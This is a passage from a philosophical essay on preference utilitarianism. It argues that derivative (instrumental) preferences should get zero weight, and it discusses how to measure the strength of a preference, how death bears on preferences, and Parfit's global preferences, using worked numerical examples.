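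The same calculation works for longer chains. If a revision course would raise her chance of passing from 50 to 75 per cent, it is worth 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 to her. If the course would make her miss a concert that she wants to hear with a strength of 2, she should go to the concert. In general, when a means M serves an end E:

strength of preference for M = (probability of E with M − probability of E without M) × utility of E

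If M serves several ends, we add up the results for each of them, and then subtract whatever M costs her.

Each term on the right-hand side of this formula is either a belief or the utility of something the person wants for its own sake. Beliefs are not benefits, and the total already includes the utility of the end if she achieves it. Suppose good snow would improve the skier's trip by 10 units, and on Monday she is 90 per cent sure of going. She then wants snow with a strength of 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is a forecast of how much the snow will help her. Once she breaks her ankle, the probability of her going is zero, and crediting her with 9 units because it snowed would treat Monday's forecast as a benefit she had received.

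People don't always follow the formula. An anxious student might want to pass his exam far more than his prospects justify. He may also want his parents' approval or dread failure for its own sake, in which case we should count those preferences. But if his preference is strong because he has misjudged how much depends on the exam, passing does him no more good than if he had judged correctly.

### Why the weight should be exactly zero

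Derivative preferences shouldn't have full weight, because that leads to double counting, but someone might still want to give them a little. We can test this against Ana's ranking of her options. Suppose she can become a doctor either by taking all four papers or without taking any, and the second option also gives her a free weekend, which she wants for its own sake with a strength of 1. She prefers the second option, because passing the papers matters to her only as a means.

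If the weight on derivative preferences is w, the first option scores 10 + 40w and the second scores 11. Any weight above 0.025 therefore puts the first option ahead, against her own ranking. A smaller weight would give the right answer here, but if the exam had 1,000 papers, any weight above 0.0001 would reverse her ranking. Any positive weight, however small, would do the same for a plan with enough steps. A negative weight would instead penalise people for needing many steps.

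The weight of zero is therefore based on what Ana wants, and it holds up well against the objection that a weight must either repeat what strength records, favour a class of preferences without a reason, or depend on a preference's content. It stops the same want from being counted twice, and Ana supplies the reason for treating the exam differently from the career. It also doesn't depend on the preference's content. If Hugo collects qualifications and wants to pass anatomy exams for their own sake, his preference counts in full, even if we think it foolish.

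The argument assumes that a theory of a person's good should follow her own reasons for wanting things. In *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, Van Weelden (2018) defends a similar assumption while discussing whether the good thing for someone who wants to dance is the dancing itself or the combination of wanting to dance and dancing. Van Weelden favours the dancing itself because that is what the person cares about, and argues that subjectivists should treat what matters to the person as what matters. This standard gives no reason to count the traveller's presence in Alaska as good for him.

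A critic who rejects the assumption could say that getting anything one wants is good in itself, whatever one's reasons for wanting it. But she would have to accept that a traveller who goes to Alaska looking for pineapples and finds none has partly succeeded. She would also lose the main reason for holding the preference-satisfaction theory, since internalism connects a person's good with what that person finds attractive, and the traveller was attracted to Alaska only by the pineapples he expected to find.

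### Are there any derivative preferences?

Mark Murphy has argued that we don't need to exclude preferences for means, because there are none. *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Murphy 1999) discusses a theory on which a person's well-being consists in states of affairs that she desires. If the traveller wanted only to see pineapples and never wanted to be in Alaska, this theory gives the right verdict about him without any special restriction.

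Pruss (2010), in *Instrumental desire*, reports an argument for this view that he got from Murphy. We attribute desires to people to explain what they do. If someone jogs because she wants to be healthy and believes that jogging promotes health, that desire and belief explain her behaviour completely, so a further desire to jog would add nothing to the explanation. Pruss notes that this supports concluding either that there are no instrumental desires or that an instrumental desire is just the desire for the end together with the belief about the means.

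It is odd to deny that people want things as means. Someone who wants to win the lottery would usually stop wanting to if he came to believe that the money would bring him nothing he wanted. If that showed that he doesn't really want to win, hardly anyone who buys a ticket would want to win. *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* also points out that we sometimes deny that people have desires we know they have. So even if we would say that the jogger doesn't really want to jog, she may still want to. Many philosophers accept an intermediate view, that instrumental desires exist but consist partly of the desires and beliefs that explain them. Cox (2020) rejects one of the main arguments for this view, which infers it from a necessary connection between instrumental desires and the states that explain them.

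Which desires we should attribute to someone may depend on what we want a theory of desire to do. *Theorizing about desire* (2008) considers someone who mistakes a plastic apple for a real one and feels tempted to eat it. In the ordinary sense, he wants to eat the thing in front of him. But if we want a theory on which satisfying a desire is good for the person who has it, we shouldn't attribute this desire to him.

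A preference utilitarian can leave this dispute open, because the total is the same on each view. If there are no derivative preferences, there is nothing to weight. If a derivative preference is just a basic preference plus a belief, counting it alongside the basic preference would count the basic preference twice. If the basic preference is only part of the derivative one, counting both would still partly double count. If the derivative preference is a wholly separate state, the argument from Ana's ranking still supports giving it no weight.

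### Things we want both as means and as ends

People often want something both for its own sake and for what it leads to. Suppose Ana's preference for becoming a doctor has a strength of 10. She would want to understand anatomy with a strength of 2 even if she had no hope of becoming a doctor, and its usefulness for her career adds another 6. She will study as hard as someone with a single preference of strength 8, but only the 2 belongs in the sum. If she becomes a doctor, we add 10 for the career and 2 for the knowledge, making 12. If she learns anatomy but never qualifies, the knowledge still contributes 2.

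In *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, Fehige and Wessels apply this idea to false beliefs. A lie can harm someone by leading him to make bad decisions. But people also have intrinsic desires not to have false beliefs, and where they do, the false belief is part of the harm as well as a cause of it. Suppose Faruk's friend lies to him about when a train leaves, and as a result he misses a party. His desire to attend the party had a strength of 5. If he also has an intrinsic desire of strength 3 not to be deceived by his friends, the lie frustrates two basic preferences and counts for −8 in all. This is not double counting, because he cares about the party and the truth separately.

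It is hard to find out how a preference divides. Ana's behaviour reveals a strength of about 8, but we can't infer the 2 and the 6 from that number alone, and she may not know them herself. In *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, Mariqueo-Russell declines to take a position on excluding instrumental desires, partly because they are difficult to distinguish from intrinsic ones, as Parfit noted. The other reasons are Murphy's view that instrumental desires may not exist, and intuitions that some of them matter in themselves.

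The distinction can be hard to apply even if it isn't arbitrary. Suppose we think there is an even chance that Ana wants to understand anatomy for its own sake with a strength of 4, and an even chance that she cares about it only as a means. Our best estimate is then (0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 0) = 2. The implied weight of one half reflects only our ignorance, and it would change to 1 or 0 if we learned the truth. The problem is more serious if there is no truth to learn. Some people may never have had an attitude definite enough to settle whether they would want the knowledge without the career. If Ana is one of them, the theory will leave her total somewhat indeterminate.

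### The report card

Heathwood has become less confident that we should ignore derivative preferences, and says that people usually accept this restriction uncritically. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), he describes a father who wants to see A's on his son's report card, which arrives with straight A's. This seems good for the father, and a desire theorist should want to agree, but the father's desire might be merely instrumental. Heathwood adds that the father may want the A's very strongly and still have to think about why they matter to him.

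The example is persuasive partly because several basic preferences may lie behind the father's wish. He might want his son to do well at school for its own sake, in which case the A's are evidence that his son is doing well, or part of what doing well is. He will probably also enjoy reading the report, and he wants that enjoyment. To isolate the grades, suppose the son failed everything, the report shows A's only because the school mixed up two pupils' records, and the father dies before reading it. It is much less plausible that these A's did the father any good.

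Now suppose the son's grades are real but will make no difference to his future, because he is certain to take over the family farm. If the father is still delighted that his son did well, and would have wanted it even knowing the grades were useless, he wanted it as an end. He may still have wanted it entirely for his son's sake. Barrett points out in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* that a parent can want a child to win an award for the child's sake or for the parent's own. This distinction is independent of the one between ends and means.

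Heathwood proposes replacing the restriction with a different one. In one sense, a person wants whatever he is disposed to try to get. In another, he wants only what genuinely appeals to him, and Heathwood thinks that only desires of this second kind matter for welfare. In one of his cases, a smoker gives up cigarettes and craves them for a month. The man gets what he most wants in the behavioural sense, which is not to smoke, but he is miserable all month. One explanation is that he wants to avoid smoking only as a means to his health. Heathwood's explanation is that smoking appeals to him and abstaining does not. Heathwood thinks that his distinction usually coincides with the one between ends and means and gives better results when it doesn't, although he says he cannot fully defend this.

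Heathwood's proposal explains the report card case well, since the A's thrill the father. But means can be thrilling too. The skier may be overjoyed to see snow on Monday, and Ana may be as excited about each of her four papers as she is about the career. If each of those excited desires counted when satisfied, splitting the exam would again make her better off. Heathwood could reply that somebody who is delighted on four occasions has had four good days. That is true, but Ana wants to feel delighted for its own sake, so counting only basic preferences still includes those days.

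The two proposals differ more clearly without the delight. Suppose Ana passes a paper, but the school closes before anyone can tell her, and she never becomes a doctor. She was eager to pass, so on Heathwood's view passing seems to have benefited her, while on the usual view it did not. The usual view looks right here, although the smoker example shows that we may need other restrictions too.

### When a means becomes an end

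In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill observes that people first want money only for what it can buy, but that many come to want it for itself. Their desire to possess it can become stronger than their desire to spend it. He says something similar about power, fame and virtue. As a hedonist, he concludes that money has become part of such a person's happiness.

A preference utilitarian can describe the change more simply. At 30, Hugo saves because he wants a house by the sea. At 60, he has the house and everything else he wants to buy, but he still prefers a larger bank balance, even when he is certain he will never spend the extra money. His preference for money began as derivative but has become basic, so it should now count. Whether the preference is basic depends on why he currently wants the money, not on how he came to want it. If we refused to count it because money is only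 good for buying things, we would be relying on a view about what is worth wanting.

But a habit left over from an old plan may not have become a basic preference. Hugo's sister may also go on saving after she has forgotten what she was saving for, yet not care when the balance rises. Heathwood discusses a similar case from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a man is disposed to turn on any radio he sees but isn't interested in hearing it or in anything else that turning it on would achieve. He doesn't seem to want the radios on for their own sake either. So a preference can be non-derivative without being basic in the sense that matters for welfare.

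### Parts and instances

Heathwood's definition includes what a thing will "otherwise realize" as well as what it will lead to, because people also want things as parts or instances of something else. Ana wants to treat patients, which is a large part of practising medicine, whereas passing an exam is a step towards it. If she wants a 30-year career with a strength of 30, and each year contributes 1, we can count either the career or the years. Counting both gives 60 because it counts the same thing twice, and adding the months would raise the total again.

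Instances can cause the same trouble, as an example from *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right* shows. Jules craves any burger with pineapple and hibiscus, and only Big Kahuna burgers have both. We can truly say that he wants to eat a Big Kahuna burger, although he doesn't think of what he wants in those terms and has no particular burger in mind. If we counted a desire for a burger with pineapple and hibiscus and another for a Big Kahuna burger, eating one burger would count as satisfying two desires. Once he sees a Big Kahuna burger on the counter and reaches for it, we could add a third desire, for that particular burger. But he wants each of these things because it would satisfy a single craving, so we should count that craving once.

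Parts and instances differ from ordinary means because getting them can itself amount to getting what the person wants. Ana may pass an exam and still never practise medicine, whereas Jules satisfies his craving by eating the burger on the counter. So even if his preference for that particular burger gets no separate weight, eating it can still make him better off.

The value of a whole may also not divide evenly among its parts. Someone who wants to run a marathon and stops after 25 miles may regard this as hardly better than not starting, while another runner might be nearly as pleased with 25 miles as with the full distance. To distinguish these cases, we have to ask how each runner ranks the possible distances and count those preferences. This avoids double counting, but we can't work out how much each distance counts from a general rule about parts and wholes.

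### What the distinction leaves open

Once we have removed derivative preferences from the sum, we still have to compare the basic ones, and the distinction doesn't help us do so because being basic is not a matter of degree. A preference can be partly basic and partly derivative, as Ana's interest in anatomy is, but its basic part is no more basic than someone else's whim. Her wish to practise medicine and her wish for a drink are both basic. The argument for ignoring the exam was that she wants it only for the sake of something else. That argument doesn't apply here, because she doesn't want the drink for the sake of medicine or medicine for the sake of the drink. If medicine should count for more, it must be because she wants it more, or because of some other relation between it and the rest of what she wants.

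## Strength, importance and the preferences on which others depend

Whether Ana wants to practise medicine more than she wants a drink depends on how we measure the strength of a preference. We could measure its felt intensity or its motivational force, which is how much it moves her to act. Fehige and Wessels also discuss the pleasure a person takes in the thought of getting what she wants. A fourth measure is how much she would risk to get what she wants.

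These measures often agree, because a desire usually has several effects at once. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Nora wants tea. She will typically make some, feel an urge for it if she has to wait, find the thought of it pleasant and keep thinking about it. But one of these effects can be strong while another is weak. Burdman argues in *Dimensions of Desire Strength* that strength has several dimensions, including how long a desire persists and how often it comes back, and that none is privileged over the others.

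Some philosophers do give priority to one effect. Fehige, in *Instrumentalism*, says that something is close to our hearts if the thought of it is pleasant and the thought of its opposite is unpleasant. For example, a parent who cares about her children's future happiness is delighted to think that they will be happy and sad to think that they won't. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, goes further and argues that to desire something just is to be disposed to take pleasure in it when one imagines it.

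John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to measure the strength of a person's preferences by the risks she would take to satisfy them. If her choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, we can assign numbers to outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. To find the numbers for Ana, we give 1 to the outcome in which she has both a medical career and tonight's drink, and 0 to the outcome in which she has neither. We then offer her a choice between the certainty of the career without the drink and a gamble that gives her both with probability p and neither otherwise. The value of p at which she has no preference between the two is her utility for the career alone.

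Suppose that p is 0.9999, so she would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of losing her career to have the drink as well, but no more. People accept small risks of great losses for minor pleasures, as when they cross a busy road to buy wine. Suppose also that she would swap a certain drink without the career for a 0.0001 chance of having both, but for no smaller chance. Then the career has a utility of 0.9999 and the drink has a utility of 0.0001.

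### When the measures disagree

At nine in the evening, Ana's craving fills her attention and medicine is not on her mind, so felt intensity favours the drink. Motivational force seems to favour it too, because she leaves her books and pours one. The third measure favours medicine, because the thought of treating her first patient delights her, while the thought of the drink is only mildly pleasant. The gambles also favour medicine, by 9,999 to 1.

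When she pours the drink, she loses perhaps an hour of revision, and that may barely affect her chances of qualifying. Her choice therefore shows how she compares the drink with an hour of revision, not with the career.

Measuring strength by risk would also settle the earlier question of whether ten years of drinks could outweigh a career. If each of the 3,650 drinks adds 0.0001, together they add 0.365, which is much less than the career's 0.9999. We don't have to give medicine any extra weight or decide whether Ana still has her desire to be a doctor while she sleeps.

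But willingness to take risks depends partly on how a person feels about risk. Suppose Ana hates uncertainty and wouldn't give up a guaranteed drink for less than a 1 per cent chance of having everything. The utility of the drink rises to 0.01, and 3,650 of them would add up to 36.5, although she doesn't want each drink any more than before. We could avoid some distortion by asking her about ten years of drinks as a single outcome, but her answer would still reflect both how much she wants the drinks and how much she dislikes gambling.

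### Griffin's ordering and Arneson's ratings

Griffin (1986), in *Well-Being*, takes the strength of a desire to be its place in an ordering, rather than its felt intensity or motivational force. The person forms this ordering calmly, with a proper appreciation of what the things she wants are like. Griffin also thinks desires have a structure. Some are for particular things, like a drink, while others are about which desires to have or how to live. When Ana ranks her desire for a drink, she can take into account that she wants to be a doctor and would rather not want the drink at all.

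An ordering does not by itself give us numbers to add. If Emily ranks a garden first, a piano second and a holiday third, we can't tell whether the garden is better for her than the piano and the holiday together unless she also ranks the combinations. If she is indifferent between the garden alone and the other two together, and the value of each doesn't depend on whether she has the others, then the garden's value to her equals the sum of theirs. An ordering that includes enough combinations, or gambles, can determine how far apart her preferences are in strength.

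The philosopher Richard Arneson describes a similar idea in his account of subjectivism about welfare, a view he rejects. On this view, a person's life goes better the more she satisfies her basic desires, with each desire weighted by how important she rates it. These weights need not be separate from the strengths of her desires, because her ratings may just measure how much she wants each thing.

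A theorist might instead multiply felt intensity by rated importance. Suppose Ana's craving for a drink has an intensity of 8 and an importance of 1, while her desire to practise medicine has an intensity of 3 and an importance of 9. The craving then scores 8 and the desire to practise medicine scores 27, whereas importance alone would give them 1 and 9. It is hard to see what intensity adds. An unsatisfied craving is unpleasant, but Ana presumably wants to avoid unpleasant experiences, and she can rate the importance of that too.

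So neither proposal needs a further weight, which would either leave Ana's ranking unchanged or reverse it, as happened with Grace's year of sailing.

Ratings can mislead us if people report what they think they should care about. Suppose Emily rates learning Latin at 9 and swimming at 3. Every summer she is free to do either, and every summer she swims and is glad she did. She may be weak-willed, or she may just believe that Latin is a worthier pursuit. If we count Latin at 9 because she thinks it is worthier, we credit her with a large benefit from something she hardly wants. This would not violate content neutrality, because we would give the same weight to anything she thought worthy, but it would measure her opinions about value instead of her preferences. A preference utilitarian should therefore ask how much Emily wants each thing when she compares them.

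### Does Griffin's ordering depend on judgements of value?

Griffin's ordering raises a related worry, because it depends on properly appreciating what one wants. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing, welfare, utility and quality of life* observes that if we count only desires formed in this way, the mere fact that someone has a desire matters much less, and the nature of what she desires matters much more. Many philosophers then say that well-being consists in having good things.

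"Appreciation" could mean knowing vividly what something involves. Ana would appreciate medicine in this sense if she knew how tired she would be after a night shift and how it would feel to tell a family that someone had died. A person can know all this and still rank medicine anywhere. But "appreciation" could also mean recognising how worthwhile something is. Someone who ranked medicine below counting blades of grass would then show that he didn't appreciate it, and the ordering would depend on objective value.

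Griffin saw the problem and asks why we should bother with informed desires if we could go straight to the features of things that make informed people want them. He answers that neither desire nor value comes first, and later philosophers have classified him both as a desire theorist and as someone who combines desire with objective value. To take this middle position, a preference utilitarian would have to give up the claim that preferences are the only source of value. She can use his account of strength if she adopts the first sense of appreciation, but she must then accept whatever ordering results, including the grass-counter's.

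### Attraction and choice

Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to try to get something and finding it genuinely appealing also gives two measures of strength. In the behavioural sense, a person's strongest desire is for whatever she would choose from the available options, her next strongest is for what she would choose if she couldn't have that, and so on. In the attraction sense, a desire's strength is how much the thing appeals to her or how enthusiastic she is about it.

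The two measures can differ greatly. Heathwood uses a case from Fred Feldman in which Lois hears a museum visitor say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees, but she knows dinosaurs are extinct, so she feels neither fear nor relief. Measured by what she would choose, her desire not to be eaten is one of the strongest she has all day, and it is satisfied. Yet it would be absurd to say that she had a far better day than if she had never overheard the remark. Measured by attraction, the desire has little or no strength, which gives the right result.

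The choice of measure can also change what a preference utilitarian recommends. In another of Heathwood's cases, you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza, and you let her have it because you think this is the selfless thing to do. You still crave it all evening, but you never wish you had chosen differently. If we go by choice, the better outcome is that she eats the slice, because you both prefer that. But suppose the slice appeals to you with a strength of 6 and to her with a strength of 5, and nothing about her eating it appeals to you. If we go by attraction, the better outcome is that you eat it. Heathwood still counts altruistic desires when their objects appeal to you. If you would also be pleased to see her enjoy the pizza, and this appeals to you with a strength of 2, then her eating it satisfies desires with a total strength of 5 + 2 = 7, against 6 if you eat it.

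Internalism ties a person's good to what attracts her, so giving no weight to merely behavioural desires is not arbitrary. The restriction applies whatever the desire is for. Even a desire to turn on radios would count if doing so appealed to the person.

However, the preferences we call fundamental don't reliably involve the strongest attraction. Heathwood cites David Hume's remark that a good causes a violent passion when it is near and a calm one when it is remote, and suggests that an unlikely good could also count as remote. We also tend to be calm about things that are secure. If Ana's place at medical school is safe, she may feel more enthusiasm for Friday's party than for her career. If the school threatened to expel her, she would care a great deal. The theory can therefore explain why losing her place would be terrible for her, but it may imply that keeping it does her little good.

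Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, also objects that the same desire can begin with enthusiasm, lose it and then regain it, which suggests that there is one kind of desire with two components. This is a minor problem for Heathwood, who is happy to describe desire as one state with two magnitudes, as long as we count only the attraction. The paper's more serious objection concerns people with anhedonia, a symptom of depression in which they lose interest or pleasure in things. Someone with a mild form may feel little excitement about her plans, yet it seems wrong to conclude that achieving them never benefits her. Heathwood does accept that a being to whom nothing appealed would gain nothing by reaching its goals, but that is easier to believe about an imaginary creature that never cared about anything than about a person who has lost her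 enthusiasm for a few months.

### Desires that don't motivate in proportion

Mariqueo-Russell proposes a different way to separate desire from action. He rejects "proportionalism", the view that desires always motivate us in proportion to their strength. In one of his examples, a man spends a sunny day handing out leaflets about air pollution when he would rather be in the park. If people always acted on their strongest desires, the man would have to want to hand out the leaflets more. Mariqueo-Russell thinks a weaker desire motivates the man out of proportion to its strength, and that this explains why doing so feels like a sacrifice.

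Depression can stop people from acting on preferences that matter deeply to them. Mariqueo-Russell discusses the testimony of a man who wanted to attend his son's wedding but feared that the emotion would be too much for him. To prepare himself, he had electroshock therapy, though he had always hated the idea. When the day came, he couldn't get out of bed, and it broke his heart. It would be perverse to say that he didn't really want to go.

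This case is persuasive because we have evidence of the man's desire apart from what he did that morning. He accepted a treatment he dreaded for a chance to be there, and he was heartbroken to miss it. The leafleting case is less clear. If the volunteer compared the two days calmly and would hand out leaflets again, then on reflection he prefers leafleting, and his sense of sacrifice may just reflect how appealing the park was. Without some measure of strength other than motivation, we could claim after any choice that the stronger desire had lost.

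Still, if proportionalism is false, a person can have a strong preference and do little about it. Mariqueo-Russell mentions forgotten desires, such as a wish to pay off a credit card before the fines start, and the urge to shout at another driver, which can strongly motivate someone but disappear when his attention shifts. So Ana's evening drink doesn't show that medicine matters less to her, and a preference utilitarian can say so without giving medicine extra weight.

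### Fleeting and long-standing desires

The angry driver also raises the question of when we should measure strength. In his work on unstable desires, Mariqueo-Russell examines the objection that desire theories give the wrong value to fleeting desires, long-standing desires and changes in strength. Suppose that for 20 years Jonas has wanted, with a strength of 6, to restore his grandfather's boat. When he finishes, he has flu and his desire has fallen to 1. A week earlier, another driver cut in front of him. For five minutes Jonas wanted, with a strength of 9, to shout at the man, and he did. If we count each desire at its strength when he satisfies it, shouting did Jonas nine times as much good as restoring the boat.

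Mariqueo-Russell concludes in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being* (2023) that desire theories need some more complexity to deal with this problem, and he considers theories that adjust for a desire's stability. The simplest adjustment would be to average the desire's strength over time. The desire for the boat averages close to 6. The urge to shout would still average 9 over the five minutes it lasts, so we would need a longer period. Over a 30-day month, which has 43,200 minutes, it averages (5 × 9) ÷ 43,200, or about 0.001.

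There are two possible reasons for making this adjustment. One is that a single moment may be a poor guide to how much someone wants something. Jonas wanted to restore the boat as much as ever, but the flu stopped him from feeling it. If this is the reason, averaging helps us measure the strength of a desire and doesn't give long-standing desires extra weight.

It is harder to justify giving a long-standing desire more weight than a recent one of the same strength. Suppose Carla has wanted to see Patagonia since she was a child, and a month ago she met someone she now wants to marry. If she wants the marriage more, after thinking about it carefully, the age of her other desire gives us no reason to put Patagonia first. She may also want to be faithful to her old ambitions, but she has already taken that preference into account. Under the month-long average, a desire that began this morning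 would also count as weak, even if it will last for the rest of her life.

### Preferences that support other preferences

Ana's preference for medicine might be fundamental because so many of her other preferences depend on it. Many of these are for means, such as passing her exams, and add nothing to the total. But medicine may also support things she wants for their own sake. Suppose leaving medical school would cause her to lose a group of friends, whom she values at 4, and her pride in being good at something difficult, which she values at 3. Leaving would then frustrate these preferences as well as her preference for medicine, which has a strength of 10, for a total of 10 + 4 + 3 = 17. If she wanted a trip to Antarctica just as strongly, but nothing else depended on it, missing the trip would frustrate a total of only 10.

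This explains why central preferences seem to matter more than isolated ones of the same strength. But the sum already includes the difference. If a theorist multiplied the preference for medicine by 1.7 to reflect its centrality, and then added the friends and the pride, Ana's loss from leaving would be 17 + 4 + 3 = 24, which counts the friends and the pride twice.

Bernard Williams (not the Williams who defends content neutrality) gave the best-known account of preferences that support a whole life. In a 1973 essay on immortality, he distinguishes desires that are conditional on being alive from "categorical" desires, which are not. A man wondering whether to kill himself may want to eat lunch if he is still alive, but that desire doesn't help him decide whether to live, whereas a desire to finish his life's work might. In later work, Williams uses the term "ground projects" for the projects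 that give someone a reason to go on living at all.

In *Practical Ethics* (1979), Peter Singer uses a similar idea to explain why killing a person, by which he means a being aware of itself as existing over time, is usually worse than killing other animals. Such a being can have preferences about its future. Killing it usually thwarts many of its most central preferences and often makes pointless what it has been doing for months or years, whereas a fish struggling on a hook may only want the pain to stop.

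Singer's claim could mean that killing someone thwarts many preferences, or one very central preference, the wish to go on living. We shouldn't add these together without checking whether they are separate. For simplicity, suppose Iris has ten projects that she will complete if and only if she lives, and her preference for completing each has a strength of 5. Suppose also that she wants to live only because of these projects, and that we can ignore duration and any desires she would form later. Her wish to live then has a strength of 10 × 5 = 50, all of which comes from the projects.

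| What we count | Iris lives | Iris dies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten projects | 50 | −50 | 100 |
| The projects and her wish to live | 100 | −100 | 200 |
| The projects and her wish to live, doubled because it is central | 150 | −150 | 300 |

Only the first row is right. For Iris, staying alive is a means to her projects, just as passing the exam is a means to Ana's career. If she survived with an injury that kept her from completing any of her projects, surviving would do her no good, as reaching Alaska did no good for the man who wanted to see pineapples.

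Most people also want to live for its own sake. If Iris has this preference with a strength of 8, we should add 8 if she lives and subtract 8 if she dies. This raises the difference between the two outcomes to 116, but we still have no reason to multiply the 8.

### Does death frustrate a project or cancel it?

All of this assumes that dying would frustrate Iris's projects. But some preferences lapse if a condition isn't met. Iris may want an umbrella on Sunday only if it rains. If it stays dry, not having one doesn't frustrate that preference. She may likewise want to play tennis on Sunday only if she is alive then. If she dies on Saturday, that preference is neither satisfied nor frustrated.

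If all ten projects are like this, the total is still 50 if Iris lives but 0 if she dies, so the difference falls from 100 to 50. A theory that counts a preference only while the person has it would give the same result for another reason, since Iris has no preferences once she is dead.

The projects also no longer give her a reason to want to live, because they only concern what happens if she is alive. Unless she wants to live for some other reason, she has no wish to live that we could give extra weight. If she does want to live for another reason, that wish is separate from the projects, and we can count it at its own strength without counting anything twice.

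Iris may want to go on having a life with projects in it, even if she doesn't care whether she completes any particular one. This preference is coherent and may be very strong, but its strength comes from how much she wants such a life. A defender of extra weight might say that the wish to live should stand in for the projects that death cancels, but we have no reason to increase the preference's strength according to how many projects her life would contain.

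Actual projects usually mix categorical preferences, which give a person reason to stay alive, with preferences that don't. To tell them apart, we can ask whether a project would give Iris any reason to undergo a painful treatment that would save her life. If she would endure it to see her daughter grow up but not to play tennis on Sunday, only the first preference is categorical. Death doesn't always frustrate a categorical preference. Iris may want her town to have a hospice whether or not she lives to see it, and if her colleagues finish the building after she dies, her preference is satisfied.

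Suppose that four of her projects are conditional on her being alive, that her colleagues would complete one of the others, and that her death would frustrate the remaining five. If we count satisfactions after death, the total if she dies is (4 × 0) + 5 − (5 × 5) = −20. The total if she lives is still 50, so the difference is 70. Two people with ten equally strong projects could therefore lose very different amounts by dying, depending on exactly what they want.

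Death can be bad for a person even if it cancels all her projects. Heathwood argues that being eaten by a dinosaur would be terrible for Lois mainly because she would lose an enormous amount of future desire satisfaction. This is plausible, but it doesn't support Singer's contrast between persons and other animals, because an animal with no plans can also lose a future full of satisfied desires. Singer's contrast depends on existing preferences about the future that death would frustrate. How much worse these preferences make killing a person depends on how strong they are and how many of them are categorical.

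## Preferences about one's whole life and about one's own preferences

Iris's wish to go on having a life with projects in it concerns her whole life, while much of what she wants on a given day concerns only that day. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) calls a preference "global" if it is about one's whole life, or about some part of one's life considered as a whole, and "local" otherwise. He finds it more plausible that only global preferences determine how well a life goes, and he argues for this mainly through a story about a drug.

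### The harmless addiction

In an example of Parfit's, he tells you that he is about to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. He says this need not worry you, because he will give you ample supplies of the drug. The injections and their after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and you will spend the rest of each day as you do now.

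You would probably prefer not to become an addict, and if he goes ahead you will always regret it. But you may not have a strong reason to object. You might dislike the thought of being addicted to anything, and carrying the drug around would be a minor nuisance.

Parfit calls a theory "summative" if it adds up all of a person's satisfied and frustrated desires, as the simple formula for welfare does. Suppose he makes you addicted to a drug and supplies it every morning. A summative theory implies that he has done you a favour, because thousands of satisfied morning desires outweigh one frustrated wish not to be an addict. Parfit thinks this is implausible even if we don't accept hedonism. A global theory avoids the conclusion by counting only your preference about whether to live as an addict.

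Someone who wants to keep the sum might instead give whole-life preferences extra weight. Suppose each morning's desire has a strength of 5 and you live for 40 years after the first injection. The mornings contribute 40 × 365 × 5 = 73,000. If your aversion to being an addict has a strength of 100 and we count it once, it needs a weight above 730 to outweigh them. (If we also add 100 to the life without the drug because your aversion is satisfied there, any weight above 365 makes that life better.) If you live for 60 years, the mornings contribute 109,500 and the weight must be above 1,095.

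No finite weight works for every length of life. If the weight is w, the aversion counts for 100w, and the mornings outweigh it after 20w days. A very large weight also has strange effects in other cases. Suppose Ana has a wish of strength 1 that she had kept a diary throughout her life. With a weight of 1,100, this wish would outweigh her desire to be rid of a pain, even if that desire had a strength of 10 on each of 100 days.

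We could give whole-life preferences absolute priority, so that local ones matter only when whole-life preferences don't favour either option. This gives the right answer about the drug however long you live. But it makes the problem with the diary worse, because Ana's faint wish would then outweigh any number of days in pain.

### Counting the aversion every day

The calculation counts your desire for the drug 14,600 times but your aversion to addiction only once, although you have the aversion for the whole 40 years. If we count the aversion every day at a strength of 100, it contributes −1,460,000, which is 20 times the size of the mornings' total. The aversion therefore outweighs the desire without any extra weight, however long you live.

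However, this depends on the aversion being stronger than the desire for the drug, and Parfit suggests that it might be far weaker. Suppose the morning desire has a strength of 50 and the aversion 10. Counting each once a day gives a daily gain of 50 − 10 = 40, so the addiction would still benefit you by 584,000 over 40 years. Giving the aversion a weight above 5 would reverse this result. The required weight would no longer grow with the length of your life, but we would still have to justify it.

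We might instead multiply each preference's strength by how long it lasts. If you inject yourself within five minutes of waking, the desire for the drug contributes 5 × 50 = 250 a day. The aversion contributes 1,440 × 10 = 14,400 if you have it for all 1,440 minutes of the day, but 20 if we count only the two minutes you spend thinking about it. The same difficulty arose with Ana's career. Parfit suspects that counting how long someone has a desire is a weakness in a theory.

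The answer in the drug case can depend on how often we count a lasting preference when we compare it with one that returns every morning, so the case doesn't show that whole-life preferences need extra weight.

### Are the morning desires worth satisfying?

Perhaps creating a desire in someone and then satisfying it does not benefit them. That would explain why the mornings seem worthless without appealing to whole-life preferences. Fehige asks whether we would do Kate a favour by painting the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red and giving her a pill that makes her wish it were red. His own view, "antifrustrationism", is that frustrating a preference is bad for someone but satisfying it only avoids that harm. On this view, the mornings contribute nothing, and the frustrated aversion makes you worse off even if it gets no extra weight. But the view implies that a life in which every preference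 is satisfied is no better for a person than never having existed. It is also hard to believe that introducing a friend to the cello does nothing for her if she comes to love playing it.

A less drastic explanation is that the injections don't appeal to you. Heathwood proposes that only desires for things that genuinely appeal to us count. If he is right, satisfying your desire for the injections each morning may contribute little or nothing to your well-being.

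To test whole-life preferences separately, we need a case in which the local satisfactions are clearly good. Parfit imagines choosing between 50 years of extremely high quality and an indefinite number of years that are barely worth living. In the first life he would be very happy, achieve great things, and love and be loved by many people. The second life would contain nothing bad, and each day would bring a few small pleasures. Suppose a day in the first life is worth 1,000 and a day in the second is worth 1. The first life then totals 50 × 365 × 1,000 = 18,250,000. The second reaches this total after 50,000 years and exceeds it the next day.

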